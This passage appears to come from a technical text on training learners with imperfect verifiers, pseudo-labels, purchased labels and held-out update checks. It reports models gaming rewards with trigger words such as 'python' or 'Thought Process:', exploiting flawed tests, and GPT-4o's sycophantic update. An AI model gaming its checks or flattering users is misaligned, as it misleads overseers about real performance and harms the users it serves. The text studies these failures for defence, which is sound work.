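| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

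Random errors were less harmful because the model couldn't make them more likely by changing how it wrote its responses. By contrast, a word that gets wrong answers accepted spreads quickly. If all eight responses to a question are wrong and only one contains the word, that response's reward is 0.875 above the group average, so training reinforces it. Once every response contains the word, all rewards are equal and learning stops.

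How well the model performs by then depends on what kind of response the word appears in. Responses with "Certainly" mostly put the word before ordinary reasoning, so performance stalled at a moderate level. With "python", the model wrote code-like text and made up the output, so rewarding the word taught it a bad method. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the average true advantage of responses that contain the trigger. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse when this average was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative average usually disappeared.

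The initial error rate can therefore be badly misleading. If a trigger word appears in 5% of responses, p starts at about 0.05 and the signal at about 0.95, but by the end p is close to 1 and the signal is close to zero. A verifier that makes fewer errors at first can even produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues found this when they compared a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer with one that accepted them on both sides. The one-sided verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate.

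Occasional use of a perfect checker helped, but how often the models needed it depended on the error. For errors that had caused a plateau, using the perfect checker on every tenth step restored most of the lost progress. For the "python" error, training still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required the perfect checker on every second step. In most cases the trigger remained, and the model learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so all further improvement came from the perfect one. A developer who later stopped using the perfect checker would have no training signal left.

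Models find such errors in real verifiers too. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted stock opening phrases. The model trained with it came to output just the words "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Retraining that judge on known triggers prevented the collapses, but a new search found other triggers that it accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

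Not every false positive is exploitable. In one experiment with incomplete program tests, the models earned undeserved rewards, but their accuracy on new problems did not fall and false positives did not increase over 800 steps. A trigger that works only sometimes is also less dangerous. When the trigger "python" got answers accepted half the time, Egashira and colleagues' models did not exploit it.

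Since the model's responses change during training, a developer needs to estimate p and n repeatedly on its current outputs. One way is to read a random sample of accepted responses. If a sample of 100 contains no errors, the true share of wrong responses among those accepted is probably below 3%. The average reward doesn't help, because it rises whether the model is learning the task or the trigger. A sudden spread of one phrase or format is also worth investigating, even if accuracy seems fine.

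### Checking synthetic data before training on it

A developer can also use a verifier to filter model-written examples before training the next model on them. This breaks the loop described in the last section at the point where one model's errors become another's training data. Suppose 30% of the examples are right, and the verifier again has p = 0.10 and n = 0.14. Out of 1,000 examples, the verifier keeps 258 right and 70 wrong, so the share of wrong examples falls from 70% to 21%. With p = 0.01, the share would fall to less than 3%.

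Filtering works least well where the generating model is weakest. If only 5% of the examples on a topic are right, the same verifier keeps 43 right and 95 wrong examples per 1,000, so most of the filtered set is still wrong. If the next model reproduced the filtered data exactly, each round of generating and filtering would multiply the odds of a right answer by (1 − n)/p, or 8.6. But wrong examples with a trigger always pass, while 14% of right ones do not, so the ratio of triggered wrong examples to right ones would grow by a factor of 1/0.86, or about 1.16, each round.

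Even a perfect filter changes the mix of questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90% of its answers right on the easy ones and 5% on the hard ones. Hard questions will make up only about 5% of what passes. A developer can avoid this by keeping the same number of correct answers for each question and generating more attempts at the hard ones, although questions that the model never solves will still drop out.

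A few bad training examples can have effects that appear only later. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers first trained six models on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which exploited a flaw in the tests. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six, both Qwen models, began exploiting the flaw within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Filtering the solutions with a correct check before the initial training removed this inherited behaviour. Filtering with the flawed tests would have let the exploiting solutions through.

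### What the learner gives up

A model trained this way improves at what the checker can check, which may be only part of what the developer wants. A checker that looks only at the final answer also rewards a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. In a test of logical rule-finding that Gupta and Joshi cite, the checker compared only the predicted labels, and on up to 74% of the hard tasks one model listed labels instead of finding the rule. Other abilities can also suffer. In another study, Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training with an imperfect rule-based reward and no correction for the reward's errors.

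Rule-based checkers also reject right answers written in unexpected forms, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". One audit tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on rewritten answers that were equivalent to the key. The strictest accepted 53.8% of these answers and the most lenient 95.2%. On general science questions, rule-based checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of right answers. A developer can have a small language model recheck the rejected answers. In one test, this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The language model can also accept wrong answers.

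A model will usually learn to avoid forms of answer that its checker rejects. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo got past the language detector by adding repeated English words. Both models then improved at arithmetic and their accuracy recovered, but the checker's defect had changed how they wrote.

The most serious problem arises when the right answer changes but the checker stays the same. An outdated answer key always accepts the old answer and rejects the new one, so on the affected questions p and n are both 1 and the signal is −1. Training then pushes as strongly towards the wrong answer as it once did towards the right one. Proofs in a fixed formal system don't go out of date, but answer keys for prices or laws do, as do tests for software whose requirements have changed. Somebody has to notice these changes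 and update the checker.

Even with an updated checker, a confident learner can be slow to learn a new answer. If it gives the old answer with probability 0.97, a group of eight responses contains the new answer only about 22% of the time, and it learns nothing from the other groups. A group of 64 contains the new answer about 86% of the time but requires eight times as much sampling. This is another reason to limit how certain the learner becomes, for example with a KL penalty. A label that states the new answer avoids the delay, because the learner doesn't have to produce the answer first.

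## Buying correct labels for a few cases

A developer who has neither an answer key nor a checking program can pay people for correct labels. Labelling every case would defeat the purpose of a self-updating learner, so the developer sets a budget, such as 3% of images or 20% of questions. The learner makes predictions for each batch, and a selection rule picks a few cases for an annotator to label. The learner then trains on these correct labels and on its own pseudo-labels for some or all of the other cases. The benefit depends on which cases the rule picks and how the learner handles the unlabelled ones.

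### Random and targeted labels

Suppose that the majority is wrong in the two-answer example, and that the developer buys true labels for a random fraction q of the updates. A labelled update raises the log-odds of the right answer by s, and an unlabelled one lowers them by s. The average change is

qs − (1 − q)s = −s(1 − 2q).

At q = 0.2 this is −0.6s, so the decline continues but is 40% slower. With s = 1, a learner that starts at 0.4 falls to 0.03 in about five updates instead of three. Random labels reverse the average decline only if q is above 0.5.

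A learner can still reach the right majority by chance, and once it does, it no longer needs labels. With q = 0.2 and s = 1, the learner that starts at 0.4 eventually gets there about one time in four. With s = 0.1, it gets there only if labelled updates at some point outnumber unlabelled ones by five, which happens about one time in a thousand.

True labels help more when they go to questions where the majority answer is wrong. If 30% of questions are like this and perfect targeting gives them the whole 20% label budget, two-thirds of their updates use true labels and their average change is +s/3. With perfect targeting, the decline on these questions reverses whenever their share is less than twice the budget.

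The developer can also skip the unlabelled updates on doubtful questions. This removes the downward push and leaves an average change of +qs, so even a small budget moves the learner in the right direction. But skipping every unlabelled case would also discard correct pseudo-labels.

### CARE and the masking control

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied these choices in reinforcement learning on about 17,400 mathematics problems. They first ran a control experiment to test whether wrong majority votes cause training to collapse. One model trained on its majority answers as usual. For another, they compared each majority answer with the true one and gave the question zero weight if the vote was wrong. Accuracy rose and then fell sharply without this masking, as He and colleagues had also found, but stayed stable with it. Qwen3 models of three sizes and a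 Phi-4 model all showed this pattern, on logic puzzles as well as mathematics.

Masking needs the true answer to every question, so it isn't a practical stabilizer, but it is good evidence that the wrong votes cause the damage. The runs covered about 540 batches, compared with 20 updates in Wilson and colleagues' more favourable test of majority votes.

Some wrong votes are more worth correcting than others. Let A be the list of advantages that the true answer gives to a group of responses, and Ã the list that the majority answer gives. The study's criterion, the corrective advantage gap, is

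‖A − Ã‖,

the square root of the sum of the squared differences. In one example, two of eight responses gave the answer 3, which became the pseudo-label, and one gave the right answer, 6. The pseudo-label gives each "3" an advantage of 1.73 and the other responses −0.58. The true answer gives the "6" an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38. The gap is 4.41.

The gap is zero when the vote is right. With eight responses, it is 5.33 when a wrong answer beats the right one by four votes to three, and 2.83 when the responses disagree but are all wrong. The criterion therefore favours questions that the model almost gets right, where a small change to the model could change the majority answer.

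Wang and colleagues prove that a larger gap lowers the maximum possible alignment between the update from the vote and the update from the true answer. In the simplest case, where the gradients of different responses are equally strong and unrelated, the alignment is 1 − gap²/16. In the example it is −0.22, so the update from the vote points slightly in the wrong direction. The guarantee is weaker when the gradients are uneven. If their squared strength varies by a factor of ten between directions, the theorem rules out only alignments above 0.73.

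Computing the gap requires the true answer, so their method, CARE, predicts the gap before buying a label. It uses two small classifiers, whose inputs include the language model's internal state, the vote counts and the response lengths. The first estimates the probability that the majority answer is right. CARE keeps the questions with the highest estimates (10% of them for the smallest Qwen3 model and 25% for the others) and trains on their majority answers, multiplying each advantage by the estimated probability. For the remaining questions, the second classifier predicts how many responses outside the majority are right, which determines the expected gap. CARE buys true answers where this gap is largest, up to 20% of all questions, and drops the rest. The two larger Qwen3 models therefore learned from only 45% of the questions they attempted.

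The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests. The models in the three middle rows, from random choice to true gap, had labels for only some questions and trained on majority answers for the other 80%.

| Training labels | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
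| 20% true, most divided votes | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% true, largest true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE, 20% true | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Random labels were barely better than votes alone, while CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap to full supervision. On the logic puzzles, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 12.4% before training, 9.4% after training on votes, 10.5% with random labels, 91.0% with CARE and 92.7% with all the true answers.

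CARE beat even selection by the true gap, which its classifiers can only estimate, so its lead must come largely from how it treats the unlabelled questions. Consistent with this, the other selection methods did better when the models trained only on the bought labels and not on the votes for the other questions. Targeting also mattered, since CARE scored lower when random picks from the same doubtful questions replaced the second classifier's choices.

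Even a 20% budget amounts to about 7,000 label requests over the two passes through the data. The study's stated aim was to maximize the score of each run's best checkpoint, so the table probably doesn't show how far the collapsing runs fell afterwards.

These results qualitatively match the two-answer example, which predicts that random labels at 20% will not stop a decline and that targeting or skipping can. But the example doesn't fully explain them. Each question came up only twice in training, so the collapse must have spread between questions through the model's shared parameters, which the example leaves out. The example also doesn't explain why, in a preliminary test, choosing questions by the gap greatly reduced collapse, while choosing at random among only the questions with wrong votes failed to prevent it.

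### A few labels per batch of images

For image classifiers, researchers have tried much smaller budgets. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Test-Time Adaptation by Synergizing Active Learning and Model Selection* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2024) labels about 3% of images, or six in a batch of 200 and two in a batch of 64. Its selection rule multiplies each image's internal features by 1 − p₁ + p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities. An image with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 keeps 95% of its feature values, while one with 0.98 and 0.01 keeps 3%. The rule then picks images so that every other image is close to one of those picked. Images the model is confident about all end up near zero, so one pick can cover them, and most labels go to varied images the model is unsure about.

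The method uses the labels first to choose a setting, such as the learning rate, and then to train. For each batch, it adapts seven copies of the model without labels, keeps the copy that scores best on the labelled images, and trains that copy on them. Tent's error on ImageNet-C ranged from 63.0% to 95.2% across seven learning rates, so the choice of setting matters.

Scoring the copies on the labels alone gave Tent an error of 90.5%, worse than both the 73.1% average across the fixed learning rates and the 82.0% without adaptation. Two images are too few to represent the rest of a stream, and a copy that fits them well may have adapted too closely to the current corruption. Li and colleagues added a penalty for predictions that differ from the frozen source model's, which cut the error to 66.0%. Averaging the scores over successive batches cut it to 62.6%, and training on the labels cut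 it to 58.4%. On the ten-class photographs, the complete method reduced Tent's average error from 27.8% to 15.9%. Labelling only one batch in ten, or 0.3% of the images, still gave errors of 17.1% and 18.6% in two tests.

*Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang and Ding, 2025) presents EATTA, which needs at most one label per batch of 64 images. EATTA adds a little random noise to each image's features and measures how much the model's confidence in its predicted class changes. It requests a label for the image with the largest change, giving priority to predicted classes that it hasn't labelled recently. The idea is that such an image lies between familiar and unfamiliar conditions, so the model can learn from it in a single update.

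One labelled image can still overwhelm the rest of the batch. The model is often wrong about it, which produces a large gradient, whereas the confident unlabelled images produce small ones. If g_L is the size of the gradient from the labelled image and g_U the size of the gradient from the unlabelled ones, EATTA multiplies the two losses by

2g_U/(g_L + g_U) and 2g_L/(g_L + g_U)

respectively. With gradients of 9 and 1, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8, so both losses contribute a gradient of 1.8. A running average keeps the weights from jumping between batches.

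The table gives errors for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, with 15 corruptions in turn and no resets. All the figures come from Wang and Ding.

| Method | Labels per batch of 64 | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 0 | 82.0 |
| Tent | 0 | 70.9 |
| ETA | 0 | 56.9 |
| Random choice, losses not balanced | 1 | 60.6 |
| EATTA | 1 every five batches | 59.0 |
| EATTA | 1 | 53.8 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 3 | 53.7 |
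| EATTA | 3 | 51.9 |

ETA, which filters its pseudo-labels carefully and buys no labels, beat simply labeling one randomly chosen image per batch. It also beat EATTA at one label every five batches, so at that rate a developer might do better buying no labels. Balancing the losses mattered more than choosing which image to label. With balanced losses, random selection gave an error of 54.7%, only 0.9 points higher than the complete method.

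Training repeatedly on a store of 300 labelled images lowered the error of the three-label version from 51.9% to 50.9%. If correct labels can change, the developer would need to remove old ones from the store.

### Right-or-wrong feedback

Judging one proposed answer is usually easier than choosing among hundreds of classes. Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback*, ask only whether the model's prediction is right, for three images in each batch of 64. Their method, BiTTA, runs the model several times with random parts switched off and averages the predictions. It requests feedback on the images with the lowest averaged confidence in the predicted class. A correct prediction gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1. For images without feedback, BiTTA also rewards predictions that stay the same after averaging and ignores the others.

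On the ten-class photographs, accuracy was 57.2% without adaptation and 78.4% with new normalization statistics. BiTTA scored 58.9% when it trained on feedback alone, 82.6% with its own stable predictions alone and 87.2% with both. Most of the gain came from these predictions, which served as pseudo-labels, whereas most methods in CARE's tests did better without pseudo-labels. This is probably because BiTTA used only the more reliable predictions, while those methods trained on every vote.

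Feedback didn't stabilize methods that use poor pseudo-labels. In a test with 100 classes, Lee and colleagues gave Tent and EATA feedback on three random images per batch. Tent's accuracy averaged 20.9% and EATA's 2.2%, compared with 33.2% for the unadapted model and 62.5% for BiTTA.

A "right" answer reveals the true class, but a "wrong" answer rules out only one class, so a less accurate model learns less from each request. BiTTA outperformed an earlier method that used the same number of full labels, but the two methods train too differently for the comparison to show that right-or-wrong feedback is as useful as a full label.

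The savings in labour are also uncertain. Lee and colleagues cite 2010 measurements by Joshi and colleagues, in which annotators took 11.7 seconds to choose among 50 classes, with a 12.7% error rate, and 1.6 seconds to make a yes-or-no judgement about whether two images belonged to the same class, with a 0.8% error rate. Checking a model's answer is a different task and may take longer, especially if the annotator has to look up what the class means.

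### Delays, unreliable selection and biased labels

Labels often arrive too late to help with the case that prompted the request. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds in this delay by requiring the model to predict first and letting a requested label influence only later predictions. Its method keeps the model frozen and uses labels from similar earlier images if those labels agree. This avoids the risk of training on a few labels, but the model doesn't improve.

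Li and colleagues estimate that labelling one image takes 3 to 5 seconds, while their method needs about 9 milliseconds of computation per image. For a batch of 200 images, labelling six would take one annotator 18 to 30 seconds, while the computation would take about 2 seconds. A learner that doesn't wait for the labels keeps training on its own errors. In the two-answer example with s = 0.01, a delay of 200 updates moves a wrong majority another 2 in log-odds, which takes 200 labelled updates to undo.

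Some methods try to choose better moments to request their limited number of labels. *TAPS* (2025) decides whether to request a label as soon as an image arrives, using a threshold that adjusts over time, instead of first collecting candidates in a buffer. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) fixes the share of batches in which the learner may request a label, then chooses both the batches and one image within each. Better timing makes labels more useful, but someone still has to be available to provide a label when the learner requests one.

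Selection rules can fail because they usually rely on the model's own predictions. On the ten-class photographs, Lee and colleagues found that the model's ordinary confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 10.0 percentage points, while BiTTA's averaged confidence differed by 6.2. Even when uncertainty is measured well, the most uncertain images may be poor choices for labelling. In Wang and Ding's test on ImageNet-C, labelling the image with the highest entropy in each batch gave an error of 61.6%, compared with 54.7% for choosing at random. They suggest that the most uncertain images are too hard to learn from in one update.

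Confident errors are more dangerous because a rule that selects uncertain cases skips them. When the right answer changes permanently, a learner that gives the old answer with probability 0.97 appears to need no help. CARE's criterion misses such errors too. If all eight responses give the same wrong answer, every advantage is zero under either label, so the gap is zero too. After a warm-up period, CARE also never requests labels for questions that its first classifier rates as reliable, so new labels can't reveal that classifier's mistakes on them.

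A developer can guard against this by spending part of the budget on labels for randomly chosen cases where the learner's confidence is high. If the learner is wrong on 2% of those cases, about 150 labels give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If an error is found, the developer should search more widely, because 150 labels are too few to correct every mistake of this kind.

The labels can be wrong, especially if another model supplies them. When a larger vision model replaced the true labels in Wang and Ding's test, EATTA's error with one label per batch rose from 53.8% to 58.0%, which was higher than ETA's error with no labels. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o misclassified an average of 40% of the images it labelled.

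Annotators who give right-or-wrong feedback have to see the model's answer, which may also bias them towards accepting a plausible mistake when they are unsure. Lee and colleagues simulated annotator errors by flipping feedback at random, which doesn't test for this bias. In the two-answer example, suppose 60% of updates on a question with a wrong majority receive labels, but annotators endorse the majority answer on a fifth of those labelled updates. Only 48% of all updates on the question then push towards the right answer, and a learner that would have recovered keeps declining. To measure the bias, a developer can have a second annotator label a random sample of the same cases without seeing the model's answers.

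## Checking each update against held-out labels

A developer who buys correct labels can keep some out of training and use them as a held-out labelled check, scoring each update and using the score to decide whether to keep it. Because the check compares the learner's answers with correct labels, it can catch a swap of "van" and "bus", which reset alarms that work without labels would miss.

The developer first freezes a copy of the learner, called the candidate. A learner that updates with every batch could pass through thousands of versions before enough labels arrived, and its score would then describe an average of past versions. The developer runs the candidate on recent cases alongside the version in use and the original model, and annotators label those cases without seeing any model's answers. The developer releases the candidate unless it scores worse than either of the others by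 more than a chosen margin. After a release, the developer keeps scoring the live model on new labels and rolls back to the last good version if accuracy falls.

The check limits how long a bad update stays in place, but it doesn't change the signal the learner trains on. In the two-answer example, a learner that starts at 0.4 will still produce mostly bad updates. As with the proof check on majority answers, the learner improves only when the right answer happens to win the vote.

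When developers roll back the weights, they also have to remove any pseudo-labels or synthetic text that the bad version added to the training store, or the restored model will train on the same errors.

### How many labels a check needs

Let p₀ be the accuracy the developer expects and p₁ a lower accuracy worth detecting. The number of labels needed is approximately

n = [z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

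Setting z_α to 1.645 gives a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when accuracy hasn't fallen, and setting z_β to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall to p₁. The table applies the formula to a model that starts at 90% accuracy, with 100 labels a day. The last column assumes the model handles 10,000 cases a day.

| Accuracy falls to | Labels needed | Days | Extra errors by then |
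|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1,470 | 15 | 3,000 |
| 85% | 250 | 3 | 1,500 |
| 80% | 70 | 1 | 1,000 |

Smaller falls in accuracy do more total harm before the check detects them, because halving the size of a fall roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it. Testing also delays improvements. If a candidate is 2 percentage points more accurate than the current model, which makes 10,000 predictions a day, testing it for 15 days before release exposes users to 3,000 errors that it would have avoided.

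The formula treats the 90% as known exactly, but usually the developer has to measure both models. Scoring them on separate samples would take about 3,030 cases each to detect a 2-point difference. Scoring them on the same cases takes far fewer labels if the update changes few answers, because cases that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison. If the candidate gets wrong 3% of cases that the current model gets right, and gets right 1% that the current model gets wrong, about 620 labels are enough. If the figures are 6% and 4%, the difference is still 2 points, but the developer needs about 1,540 labels.

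With too few labels, the result depends mostly on whether the developer requires evidence to block an update or to accept it. If the current model is 90% accurate and the developer has 100 labels, a rule that blocks only updates that are significantly worse than 90% would let through a candidate at 88% more than four times in five. If the developer instead requires significant evidence that the candidate is better than 88%, a candidate as good as the current model would pass only about one time in eight. The stricter rule suits a learner that trains on its own answers, because its updates are unreliable, but at this sample size it would stop nearly all learning.

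Average accuracy can also hide a serious loss in a rare class. If 2% of cases belong to a class and accuracy on it falls from 90% to 80%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.2 points. Detecting that fall takes about 70 labels from the class, or 35 days of collection at two a day. A developer can label extra cases from rare classes and give them less weight when calculating the overall score.

### False alarms from repeated tests

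If a developer tests the live model every day at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in thirty independent tests is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, even if accuracy never changes. Dividing the 5% equally among the thirty tests keeps that chance below 5%, but detecting a fall in accuracy to 88% in one of those tests would then take about 3,330 labels instead of 1,470.

Letting evidence accumulate is more efficient. In a group sequential test, the developer plans several looks at a growing set of labels and divides the permitted chance of error among them. A large fall in performance triggers an alarm at an early look, while a small one takes longer to detect.

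An unnecessary rollback usually does less harm than a missed failure, but if unnecessary rollbacks happen most months, the learner will keep losing improvements.

### Bio-creep

A model can get steadily worse even if each update passes its test. If the test allows each update to be one point worse than the last, the model can lose ten points over ten updates. Drug researchers call a similar problem bio-creep, which can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the one approved before it.

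In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the problem for medical software that gives yes-or-no diagnoses. They scored models on sensitivity (the share of sick patients identified) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared). An update was acceptable if it was no more than 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

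In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse than the current model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Every proposal was acceptable by this definition, but adopting any two in a row made the model 1.25 points worse on both measures. In a second simulation, proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. In a third, the developer retrained the model on a growing collection of correct labels. The table shows sensitivity under five approval rules.

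| Approval rule | Worsening updates, final (%) | Rising and falling updates, final (%) | Growing data, average over the run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1 | 92.2 |
| Test against the last approved model | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 |
| Test against the original model | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 |
| Test against all approved models | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 |

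Testing only against the last approved model allowed bio-creep. Testing only against the original prevented it but failed in the second simulation, because once the model had improved, almost any later version still beat the original. Testing against every approved model avoided both failures. That rule also limited errors more strictly, allowing an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds. Each candidate's test used up part of this allowance until the test left the window. With a new candidate in every round, an equal split would give each test an error rate of slightly more than 1%.

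The last column shows the loss in adaptivity. When updates were good, approving every update gave an average sensitivity almost 10 points higher than the strictest rule did. The difference came from delay, since all four rules that allowed updates ended the run at about 95% or 96%.

These results assume that patients and data sources stay much the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated models whose relative accuracy kept changing, so that an update could look better during the test and be worse afterwards. In that simulation, testing against all approved models ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. This is a problem because changing conditions are the usual reason for using a self-updating learner. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), studies how to design approval rules for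 data that shift over time. When the ranking of models changes quickly, old labels predict future performance poorly under any rule. Feng and colleagues suggest having experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

### Reusing the same test cases

A fixed test set becomes less reliable the more it is used. The learner never trains on it, but the developer, or the program that proposes updates, learns something from each result about which answers score well.

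Repeated checks against the same held-out labels can quickly inflate a score without real improvement. As an extreme example, if someone submits 400 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each set will score close to 50%. If they then reverse every set that scored below 50% and take the majority answer on each question, the combined answers will score about 69% on this test and 50% on any other. An automatic loop that proposes many updates and keeps the ones that score best is a slower version of the same procedure.

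Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied the problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Their method reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a fixed amount. Otherwise the team sees its old best score again. In the example, if the best score so far is 50% and the required improvement is 5 points, fewer than one random set in a thousand would produce a new score, so the submitter wouldn't know which sets to reverse. Blum and Hardt proved that the leaderboard stays accurate even when teams adapt to its feedback, and they tested the method on submissions to a real Kaggle competition.

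When checking updates, a developer can report a score only if a candidate clearly beats the best version so far, but small improvements then go unnoticed. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases needed grows roughly with M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts a competition participant holds and ε is the permitted error in the scores. Halving the error takes about eight times as many cases. Several learners that share a test set but receive separate feedback would act like several accounts, so it is safer to give them one shared record.

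*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) takes a different approach, a reusable holdout managed by an algorithm called Thresholdout. The algorithm compares a model's score on the training set with its score on the held-out set. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus a little random noise, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with noise added. Once it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops returning scores.

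To use Thresholdout with a self-updating learner, the developer would need a second set of correctly labelled cases to serve as the training set. If the training labels were the learner's own pseudo-labels, its training score would be high whether or not it was right, so that score would often differ from the held-out score and the budget would soon run out. The protection is also limited, because the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set (*The Generic Holdout*, 2018).

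Neither method stops a test set from going out of date. Collecting new labels for each candidate solves both problems, and Feng and colleagues' error limits depend on testing with data collected after the candidate was fixed. The developer can add the labels to the training data once the test is over. At 100 labels a day, however, deciding whether a candidate causes a 2-point fall would take about two weeks.

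### When decisions determine which cases get labels

The labelled cases so far have been a random sample, but in practice the model's own decisions often determine which cases people examine. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a credit-screening system that proposes changes to its own rules, usually one parameter or clause at a time. Feedback arrives in windows of 500 cases. Analysts review every case the system flags but only 5% of the cases it clears, so they see all its false alarms but few of its misses.

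Suppose a window contains 30 false alarms and 20 misses. The analysts will see all 30 false alarms but, on average, only one miss. In about 36% of windows like this, they will see no misses. A learner that tries to reduce the visible errors will flag fewer cases, which increases the misses that nobody sees. Counting each audited case 20 times corrects the average, but the estimate would still be noisy, jumping between 0, 20 and 40 misses.

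The credit system guards against this by testing each proposed change on a separate pool of cases before adopting it. It can test up to nine small changes per window, so a pool that stayed the same for long would gradually become a less reliable test.

### When the model changes the outcomes

A useful prediction can also look wrong because people acted on it. If a hospital model warns that a patient will deteriorate and doctors prevent it, the record shows a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reports a simulation of this effect with a published model and real patient records. When the model predicted a bad outcome for an untreated patient, the researchers added a treatment to the record with a chosen probability. If that patient had originally had a bad outcome, they then removed the outcome with a second chosen probability, to represent a treatment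 that worked. On the changed records, both measures of how well the model separated high-risk from low-risk patients fell sharply as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although its real predictive ability hadn't changed.

This can mislead an update check. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment. The current model flags 80 of those 100, and treatment prevents 48 of the 80 cases. The record now contains 52 deteriorations, of which the model flagged 32, so its sensitivity appears to be 62% instead of 80%. A candidate that would flag 70 of the original 100 is worse, but suppose those 70 include all 20 patients whom the current model missed. All 20 of those deteriorations are in the record, along with an average of 20 of the candidate's other 50, because treatment prevented 60% of the cases the current model flagged. The candidate will therefore appear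 to catch 40 of the 52 on average, or 77%, and will pass the check.

Retraining can create a cycle. Suppose 50% of patients in a high-risk group deteriorate without treatment and 10% deteriorate with it, and the model flags any group whose estimated risk is above 30%. Doctors treat the flagged patients, so retraining on the latest records lowers the estimate to 10%. The new estimate matches held-out records from the same period, so the update passes and doctors stop receiving warnings. Without treatment, half the group then deteriorates, the next retraining restores the warning, and the cycle repeats. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) cites two papers by Adam, Chang and colleagues, from 2020 and 2022, on feedback loops of this kind in healthcare.

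One remedy is to withhold the model's predictions for a random share of patients, whose doctors then decide as they would have without the model. Outcomes in this group show how well the model and any candidate would have predicted. But withholding predictions can do serious harm. In the example, using the model prevents 48 deteriorations per 1,000 patients. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% takes about 110 deteriorations, which requires withholding predictions for about 1,100 patients. About 53 of them would deteriorate unnecessarily. Withholding predictions from a smaller share of patients only spreads the same harm over a longer time. This remedy is easier to defend for a new model whose benefit is still in doubt.

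Randomized exploration instead changes some of the decisions at random. A lender could approve a random 2% of the applicants that its model would reject, see who repays, and count each of them 50 times in the test so that they represent the whole group. Some of those loans will default. Limiting the experiment to borderline applicants reduces the losses but misses applicants whom the model confidently and wrongly rejects. Where random decisions would be unethical, the developer should at least record who received treatment and why. Statistical methods can then adjust for treatment, but only to the extent that the records capture what influenced it.

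### The GPT-4o rollback

A check can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks.

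The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers, although the model wasn't training itself continuously. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, and a small user trial. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

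More trial users probably wouldn't have helped, because the trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn favorable ratings. A larger sample would have measured approval more precisely without showing whether users were better off. The same problem arises when a developer tests a learner with the verifier that trained it. At least one measure has to come from a source that the training didn't use, and the expert testers were the closest to such a source here.

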